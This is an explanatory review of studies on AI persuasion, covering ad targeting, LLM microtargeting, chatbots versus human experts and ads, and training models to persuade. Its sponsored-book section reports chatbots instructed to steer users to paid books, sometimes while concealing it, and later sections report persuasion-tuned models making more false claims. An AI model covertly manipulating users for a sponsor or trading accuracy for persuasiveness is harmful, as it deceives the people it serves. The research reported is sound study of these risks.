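Random assignment made the two groups of advertisers in the AdLlama test comparable, but divergent delivery means that Meta's system could still have shown AdLlama's texts to different kinds of people. Some of the 6.7% gain may therefore come from a better match between text and audience rather than from better writing. The reward model's training data may have the same weakness, because the paired ads had identical targeting settings but weren't necessarily seen by the same kinds of people.

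Researchers can reduce the problem by giving every version the same goal, audience, budget and placement. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests set up this way, but they could find only 20 that advertisers had run, and added one of their own. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a field experiment on social media comments, where the researchers had the platform optimise for reach instead of engagement. This should have made the system less likely to favour people who tend to click.

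### Does tailoring make political messages more persuasive?

Because clicks don't measure opinions, researchers test political targeting with surveys. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured how more than 20,000 people responded to ads from two policy campaigns. They used the results to predict which ad would work best on each kind of person. They then compared this targeting with other strategies, including showing everyone the single best ad.

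When all the ads promoted the same policy, targeting increased persuasion by about 70% on average, but the benefit differed greatly between the two policies. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting on one attribute worked just as well as targeting on several, and MIT Sloan reported that combining attributes such as ideology, age and moral values brought no further benefit. A campaign that knows one useful fact about each voter may gain little from a detailed psychological profile.

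A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from existing ads. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages using up to nine facts participants gave about themselves. Other participants read a message written without personal information, or one tailored to the wrong attributes. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message raised support compared with a control group.

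| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Not tailored | Tailored to the wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The untailored messages were the most persuasive on average, although their lead over correctly tailored ones was not statistically significant. On China and NATO, the untailored messages were significantly better. Adding more facts about the reader made no reliable difference. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person were, on average, only half as persuasive as untailored ones.

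The results may differ because Tappin and colleagues had data on how people had responded to each ad, while GPT-4 had to guess what would appeal to, say, an older Republican. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have misjudged what such groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. If so, behavioural data matters more for targeting than fluent writing does. The two studies used different issues and messages, so we can't tell from them whether this is true.

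Other studies of tailored AI messages have mixed results. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that AI messages changed attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. But Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found a small, consistent advantage for ads matched to people's personalities. They estimate that matching would lead about 2,490 more people in every 100,000 to rate an ad above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale. How persuasive people find an ad may differ from how much it changes their views.

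Hackenburg and Margetts tested one model with one kind of prompt. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they agree with critics that their result doesn't rule out gains from personalisation, and say that such gains may appear with stronger models or other methods.

Choosing a good ad for everyone may be more useful than tailoring ads. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. The features that made ads persuasive were not consistent between the 2018 and 2020 elections, so campaigns could not rely on the same ones each time. Testing could still help them avoid weak ads, which might matter in a close race. Rich campaigns would benefit most, because they can afford to show the ad that tested best to more people.

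### What happened when Facebook removed political ads

In survey experiments, people read or watch a message because researchers ask them to. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* tested political ads in ordinary feeds instead. In the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues replaced political ads with non-political ones for randomly chosen users. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

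The removal had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, views of Donald Trump, turnout or any other main outcome. For Trump's favourability, the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 0.024 standard deviations. By comparison, switching on X's algorithm in 2023 shifted political attitudes by about 0.12 standard deviations, though on a different measure and in a different year.

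The experiment also tested targeting. For one group on Facebook, the researchers removed only ads targeted with data the advertiser had supplied, such as a list of supporters. These made up about 62% of the political ads the Facebook control group saw. Without them, users saw an average of 0.55 presidential ads a week instead of 4.7. Removing them made no reliable difference either. Support for Trump rose slightly, but the change was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, and removing all political ads produced no such rise.

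The ads themselves help explain the result. Campaigns showed most presidential ads to their own supporters, and 46% of those on Facebook were meant to raise donations, while 26% were meant to persuade. Targeting can be very good at finding donors without changing anyone's opinion. The median Facebook user also saw only about nine political ads a week.

A small effect could still be worth paying for. A Cato Institute brief on the study puts the upper limit at 30 net votes per $1,000 of extra advertising, compared with an estimated 6 for television. The true figure could be anywhere below that limit, including zero, so the study doesn't show that online ads were more cost-effective than television ads. The experiment also covered only the last weeks of a polarised election that the news media followed closely. Ads might have a larger effect earlier in a campaign, or in a contest where voters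 know less about the candidates.

### A chatbot against search listings

A chatbot that recommends products learns from the conversation what the user wants, chooses which products to show and writes the descriptions, whereas Meta's system handles these tasks separately. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared such chatbots directly with paid placement in search results.

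The researchers asked 2,012 US ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. A random fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored". Some participants used a search engine that put the sponsored books at the top of each page without labelling them. Others talked to one of five general-purpose models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

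One version of the chatbot placed the sponsored book first in a row of five but gave every book its ordinary description. Another also had instructions to persuade the user to pick the sponsored book. Two further versions added either a warning and "Sponsored" labels, or instructions to hide the persuasion. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured.

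| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would have given 20%, so placement in search had little or no effect. Replacing search with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34 percentage points, and the five models did not differ significantly. None had special training in selling books for this experiment. The "Sponsored" labels and the warning lowered the rate by less than six points, which was not statistically significant.

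The models gave sponsored books longer and more enthusiastic descriptions, and often connected them to what the user had said. They also described the other books flatly or added warnings about them. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models treated the other books this way. This is only a correlation, because the models determined when each tactic was used, and some users may have been easier to persuade from the start.

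Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuasion created genuine conviction. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. But in every version, more than 60% took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most people evidently cared little about the book they had picked, which probably made them easy to persuade. The chatbots changed which book people chose without making them significantly more likely to want one. Persuasion could be much harder when people care more about the choice, such as whether to switch mortgages.

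This is a head-to-head test, but the search engine was a weak specialist. It matched books to the user's query, then picked the sponsored ones at random from the results. A commercial ad system would use bids and predicted responses to find a sponsored book the user was likely to want, and the seller could supply click-tested text. The chatbots also had to promote randomly chosen books, so better matching might have helped them too. The experiment shows that general-purpose models can sell far better than simple placement does, but it doesn't test whether they can outsell a fully optimised ad system.

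In this experiment, selling space in a chatbot attracted about 27% of choices, while selling influence over its answers attracted 61%. A company with a large chatbot audience could switch from selling space to selling influence by changing the model's instructions, with no new training.

Users can partly protect themselves with a short request to the model. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites earlier tests in which most of 23 leading models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In its own tests, the most effective wording of the request cut the rate of such recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. These tests measured what the models recommended, not what people bought. Users also have to think to make the request, and only 22% of the people whom Salvi and colleagues'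 chatbots openly tried to persuade noticed any bias.

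## How persuasive are general-purpose models in conversation?

Most people cared little about which ebook a chatbot sold them, but political views are usually harder to shift. Researchers have tested whether general-purpose models can shift them more than members of the public, champion debaters, professional fundraisers and campaign ads can. The models were more persuasive in nearly all of these comparisons, at least in typed conversations with paid participants. Only a few years earlier, a system built only for debating couldn't match human experts.

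### A system built to debate

IBM began developing Project Debater in 2012. In February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, before a live audience, arguing that governments should subsidise preschool. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the system as a chain of separate programs.

One program searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences containing claims or evidence about the topic, and classified each sentence by the side it supported. Another matched the topic to a store of general arguments that people had written or edited, such as that bans create black markets. To rebut an opponent, the system listed points the other side might make, checked a transcript of the opponent's speech for them and picked suitable replies. It then grouped its best material by theme and fitted it into a template. Mistakes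 at one stage carried through to the speech; for example, the system brought up livestock when debating the motion that "we should increase the use of artificial insemination".

In a public debate, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more votes wins. This is a poor way to measure how persuasive a system is. Before the 2019 debate, 79% of the audience already favoured subsidies, so Project Debater could win over at most 21%, while its opponent, Natarajan, could win over up to 87%.

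Slonim and colleagues had crowd workers read opening speeches on 78 topics without knowing their source. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Project Debater scored significantly lower than expert human debaters but higher than every other automatic system, including GPT-2, an early general language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to write speeches.

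This test directly compared a purpose-built system with a language model, GPT-2, and the purpose-built system won. But GPT-2 was far weaker than today's models, and the ratings measured the quality of a speech, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a single neural network could handle a whole debate, but general-purpose models now do so without a separate program for each step.

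### Level with people until 2025

The first generations of chatbots were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined twelve comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between the AI's average result and the humans', divided by the standard deviation. The combined value was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. A difference that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

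The results behind this average varied by much more than chance would explain. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. When the researchers analysed several features of the studies together, AI did better in conversations, but they warn that twelve results are too few for this analysis to be reliable.

The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. The meta-analysis is good evidence that early chatbots had no general advantage over people, but it doesn't cover later models.

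### Frontier models against expert humans

The largest test of newer models is reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and other universities. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaders were frontier models, the most capable available at the time, and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

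In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The researchers tried to give the human side a fair chance. They held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited the best to compete. They also recruited debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers, who came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except ordinary members of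 the public, the best performer won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All five leads are statistically significant. The elite debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as ordinary members of the public, but had only about two-thirds of the AI's effect. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

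Even the best individual human persuaders seem to have been less persuasive than the AI was on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

The experiment shows that general-purpose models can out-persuade skilled people in typed conversation, but it can't show whether they would beat a program trained to change opinions. Such a program might also do better than the best debater, for the same reasons the chatbots did.

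The models had no extra training in persuasion for this study, but their instructions told them to rely on information, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion* had already identified as the most effective strategy. This is a modest form of elicitation that anyone who can write a prompt can copy.

Some features of the chat put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared paragraphs. Canvassers also normally work in person, where tone of voice and rapport may matter more.

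### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The second experiment tested whether these differences explained the AI's lead, by coaching the debaters and by slowing down the AI.

The coaching was extensive. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 returning debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. Measured against the AI in each experiment separately, the gap narrowed from 6.0 points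 to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that combines the first three experiments.)

Slowing down the AI had a much larger effect. The researchers delayed its replies by about 92 seconds and told it to write messages as short as the debaters'. Models follow such instructions loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. If the debaters averaged 51 words and the model had averaged 57 over the first half of the experiment, the new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5, or 45 words, which would bring the final average to 51.

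With these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The models' advantage therefore seems to depend on how much and how fast they can write, rather than on better word choice.

Hackenburg and colleagues think claim density explains this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants' ratings also fit this account. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7.

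This is good evidence that information matters, but the limits changed the AI's speed and the length of its messages as well as the number of claims, so any of the three could be partly responsible. For example, rapid, long messages may leave people less time to think of objections.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain the debaters' results either. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so the debaters must have gone from roughly three claims to between four and five. They were then as persuasive as a restricted AI that made about 12. Across all the conversations, after adjusting for the number of claims, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). People may persuade more with each claim than AI does, while AI may compensate by making more claims.

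It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. If the last explanation is right, a model could persuade people with weak arguments as long as it made plenty of them.

The accuracy of the claims seems to matter less than their number, since the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also poor at telling when a persuader was misleading them. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Within a single conversation, then, frequent errors may do little to make a general-purpose model less persuasive.

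### Chatbots against campaign ads

Ads are a better comparison than professional debaters for judging whether chatbots would give a campaign something new, because campaigns spend heavily on ads, while debaters rarely persuade voters one at a time.

The first comparisons were indirect. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that three rounds of messages increased support for the candidate the chatbot argued for by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale.

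The chatbots had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where fewer people probably had fixed views, the shifts were above 10 points. Discussing policy worked better than discussing personality, and providing facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

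The figures for ads came from other experiments, with different participants and settings, so "four times" is only a rough guide. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they randomly assigned participants to chat with one of four models, watch a political ad or see something unrelated. In the 43-second immigration ad, a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

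The video ad raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Every model beat the ad, with gains ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer a person's own objections. In one sample conversation, a participant worried about the cost and about whether colleges had enough places. The chatbot replied that states such as California and Texas had seen net gains, that many colleges had spare capacity, and that the students would still pay fees.

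On a second issue, a higher minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the opposing ad with a blank page. Chen, Kalla and Le therefore used a figure for the ad from an earlier experiment, adjusting it for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjusted figure was 5.9% of people moved, compared with 13.6% for the chatbots. The ad's unadjusted figure, 9.7%, is also lower than the chatbots', but this is again a comparison across studies.

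The immigration result is the closest test against an established tool of influence, but it covers only one ad on one issue. The ad lasted 43 seconds, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, and could last over eight minutes. The ad may well have been more effective per minute. No targeting system chose the ad for its viewers, so the experiment doesn't compare chatbots with the specialist software described in the previous section.

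A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models without an ad. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Half received a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the information strategy from *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. The table shows the increase in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information strategy |
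|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the information strategy. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about two to five points, but an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, showed the same pattern in the first experiment (17.1 with the plain instruction and 12.7 with the information strategy). Averaged over all the models, the information strategy brought no benefit in either experiment. If GPT-5.4 behaves like GPT-5, it may be more persuasive than the contest with expert humans showed.

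Chen, Kalla and Le also found evidence that complicates the claim-density account. They had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with changes of opinion, but urging people to act, for example by phoning their representative, had a strong one. That doesn't prove such appeals work, because a chatbot may suggest action when the person already seems to be starting to agree. Rating the use of evidence is also different from counting claims. Both sets of results may be right if facts are more persuasive from some models, and on some topics, than others.

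### From opinions to actions

A campaign may care more about whether people sign, donate or vote than about what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* whether the conversations that change opinions are also the ones that produce action. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, frontier models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on issues such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

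Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which are large effects for about seven minutes of conversation. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

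The difference is clearest for the information strategy, which in the second experiment was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, with an increase of 16.2 points. The increase was 21.2 points when the model helped people plan exactly when and how they would act, and 23.7 points when it could choose freely among all the strategies.

A likely reason is that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, and produced signatures mainly among those who already did. Someone who already agrees that child poverty is a scandal can't agree much more, but may not yet have signed anything.

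Still, the lack of correlation is less certain than the effects themselves. With 15 comparisons, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is even wider. All eight strategies also gained similar numbers of signatures, which makes any pattern harder to see. But 15 comparisons were enough to show a very strong correlation (0.87) between how much people felt they had learned and how far their opinions moved. If opinions and signatures were linked that closely, the experiment would probably have detected it.

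Specialist ad systems learn from clicks, which are actions, while most chatbot experiments measure opinions. A chatbot could change opinions more than an ad system does and still be worse at getting people to act. Similarly, a model trained to maximise changes of opinion might learn to supply facts when a campaign needs its existing supporters to act.

The last experiment with expert persuaders did measure an action. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 of them talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,019 to one of 18 professional canvassers, while a control group of 341 had a non-political chat. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. This time the researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, a form of information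 that had worked well in the petition experiments.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to donate (6 percentage points more than the canvassers did), and its donors also gave larger amounts. This is the clearest evidence so far that a general-purpose model can beat professionals at their own job. But the canvassers were typing to strangers, and the money came from a bonus participants had only just received, which is easier to ask for than a monthly payment from someone's own bank account.

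### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI's remaining effect was small but statistically significant (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. The researchers preregistered the original experiments but not the follow-up, so its results deserve a little more caution. They do weaken the objection that participants in such experiments merely tell researchers what they want to hear, since people would have little reason to still be doing that after many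 months.

Most of the AI's effect had nevertheless faded, with about 14% remaining. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of their election chatbots' effect remained after one month, a much shorter period. A campaign that relied on a single conversation would therefore want to hold it close to polling day.

The donation experiment found no detectable lasting effect. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to the canvassers gave reliably more than the control group. This matters less for a charity than it would for a political party, because the charity keeps the money from the first conversation even if the donor's enthusiasm fades. A lasting change of opinion may require repeated conversations, and these experiments don't show whether further conversations would add to the effect or only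 restore it.

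## Does training a model to persuade beat making it larger?

The chatbots that out-persuaded debaters and canvassers had instructions to persuade, but no training for it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two ways to make a chatbot more persuasive: making the model larger, and training it on records of what had changed people's minds. They ran the same models with and without the extra training, so their study is the most direct evidence so far on whether persuasiveness comes from general ability or from specialisation.

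The study, published in *Science* in December 2025, consists of three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

### What a larger model gains

The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computation in its pre-training. For open models, whose details are public, their figures fit a common rule of thumb:

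computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, has 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 7.2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. For closed models, the researchers relied on outside estimates. Pre-training the largest model, xAI's Grok 3, probably took around 64,000 times as much computation as the smallest.

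Larger models usually also get more careful post-training, so it is hard to tell how much size alone contributes to persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave a set of open models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, which taught them to chat but didn't train them to persuade. They then estimated how much persuasiveness rose with each tenfold increase in computation.

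| Models | Gain per tenfold increase (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Larger models are more persuasive if their post-training is the same, but each extra point takes far more computation than the last. Each tenfold increase in computation adds about 1.8 points, so going from one unit to ten gains as much as going from ten to 100. An earlier study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, also gave its open models the same post-training and found diminishing returns for short written messages.

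Among models that their developers had post-trained, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, which probably took more than five times as much computation, moved them 10.5 points, and Grok 3, with about twelve times as much, moved them about 9. But there were only a few of these models, and their training differed in ways that outsiders can't see, which could hide a real benefit of size.

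The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive, although both are thought to be the same size. The trend across all models predicts a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computation.

*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, cites this gap as further evidence that post-training matters more than size. That is right, but the gap isn't evidence for specialisation, because as far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI was improving a general product, not training a model to persuade. Ordinary updates can apparently make a chatbot much more persuasive without anyone intending it.

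### Teaching a model from successful conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues tested specialised training on two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. They tried two methods on each version, separately and together.

One method was to train the models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the researchers' first experiment. This supervised fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. A likely reason is that a conversation's success depends heavily on the person. Someone who was already close to changing her mind might move 40 points after a mediocre argument, and the model would learn to copy that argument.

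The other method was filtering. At every turn, Llama wrote at least 12 drafts, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would lead to the most persuasive conversation. This added 2.32 points on average and helped about equally whether or not the model had also learned by imitation. The small Llama improved from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) concludes that training can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as huge proprietary ones.

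The small Llama matched only an older version of GPT-4o, and the March 2025 version was still nearly 3 points ahead. The Llama also relied on a reward model to choose its replies, and that reward model was a retrained GPT-4o hosted by OpenAI. A campaign therefore couldn't run the whole system on a laptop, although a smaller reward model might work nearly as well.

### Converting training into size

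The slope for open models gives a rough way to compare training with size. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.83 points, a gain of g points is worth this much extra computation:

multiplier = 10^(g / 1.83)

For the reward model's 2.32 points, the exponent is 2.32 / 1.83, or about 1.268. Making the open models equally persuasive through size alone would therefore take 10^1.268, or about 18.5, times as much pre-training. The table applies the same formula to the study's other results.

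| Change | Gain (points) | Equivalent increase in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 | 18.5 times |
| Adding a reward model to leading closed models | 0.63 | 2.2 times |
| Instructing models to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 18 times |
| Giving models personal information | 0.43 | 1.7 times |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 | 82 times |

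These figures assume that the slope applies to the model in question and stays the same as models grow. This assumption is reasonable for the two Llamas but doubtful for closed models, whose own slope was close to zero and very uncertain. Even for the Llamas, the slope's 95% interval means that 2.32 points could be equivalent to about 11 to 43 times more computation, not counting the uncertainty in the 2.32 itself.

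The comparison also leaves out the cost of specialisation. Training the system required paying for tens of thousands of conversations with people, and the finished system writes and scores a dozen replies for every one it sends. These costs are tiny compared with the cost of pre-training a leading model, but they could matter to a small group with little money.

The large Llama took about 51 times as much computation to train as the small one, so the slope predicts a lead of about 3.1 points. The reward model improved the small Llama by almost as much, about 3 points. A system's training computation is therefore a poor guide to its persuasiveness unless one also knows what training and filtering followed.

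### Why the strongest models gained so little

Hackenburg and colleagues also added the reward model to closed models from OpenAI and xAI. In one experiment it made no difference (−0.08 points), and in another it added 0.80 points. The weighted average was 0.63 points, about a quarter of the gain for the Llama models.

The researchers suggest that developers' post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect reward model would then add about 0.8 points per reply if the standard deviation is half a point, but only about 0.16 if it is a tenth of a point. Writing more drafts helps little, since the best of 20 is on average only 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A real reward model makes mistakes,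 so it would add less.

If this explanation is right, the small gain reflects a limit of filtering, which can only select something the model was already likely to write. Training that changes the model itself, as Meta's did with AdLlama, could produce replies the model would otherwise rarely write. The researchers also used the same instructions for every draft in a set, so the reward model could choose between two factual replies, for example, but not between a factual reply and a story. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what a reward model can achieve.

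The strongest models may instead have gained little because they were already nearly as persuasive as a short conversation allows. The experiments can't show which explanation is correct. Better training could make leading models much more persuasive if a lack of variety was the problem, but not if they were already near that limit.

### Personal information and factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.43 points on average, though many people expect persuasive AI to work by exploiting personal data. None of the three methods they tested added more than one point. The first put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, the second trained models on conversations that included this information, and the third gave it to the reward model. The second and third also used details such as age, education and party.

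The main evidence on the other side is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study of 900 people debating GPT-4 or each other. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports that GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponent, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information. If the human's chance was 50%, GPT-4's would be about 64%. But this comparison changes the persuader as well as the information, so the whole difference can't be attributed to personalisation.

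Telling a model how to argue made more difference than telling it whom it was arguing with. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive, and no other strategy came close. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction. The facts-and-evidence instruction requires no training, yet it increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did on the Llamas.

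The researchers think both methods work mainly by increasing the number of factual claims. Across the strategies they compared, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. But at that rate, the 1.15 claims the reward model added per conversation would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it gained. Either the reward model also selected for something else, such as relevance or tone, or the rate from the strategies doesn't apply to it.

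### The cost in accuracy

Using a language model with web search, which they checked against professional fact-checkers, the researchers rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. They rated 81% as more accurate than not. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

- The reward model lowered the Llamas' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.
- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a share 12.5 points lower than the August 2024 version.
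- When that newer version had instructions to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

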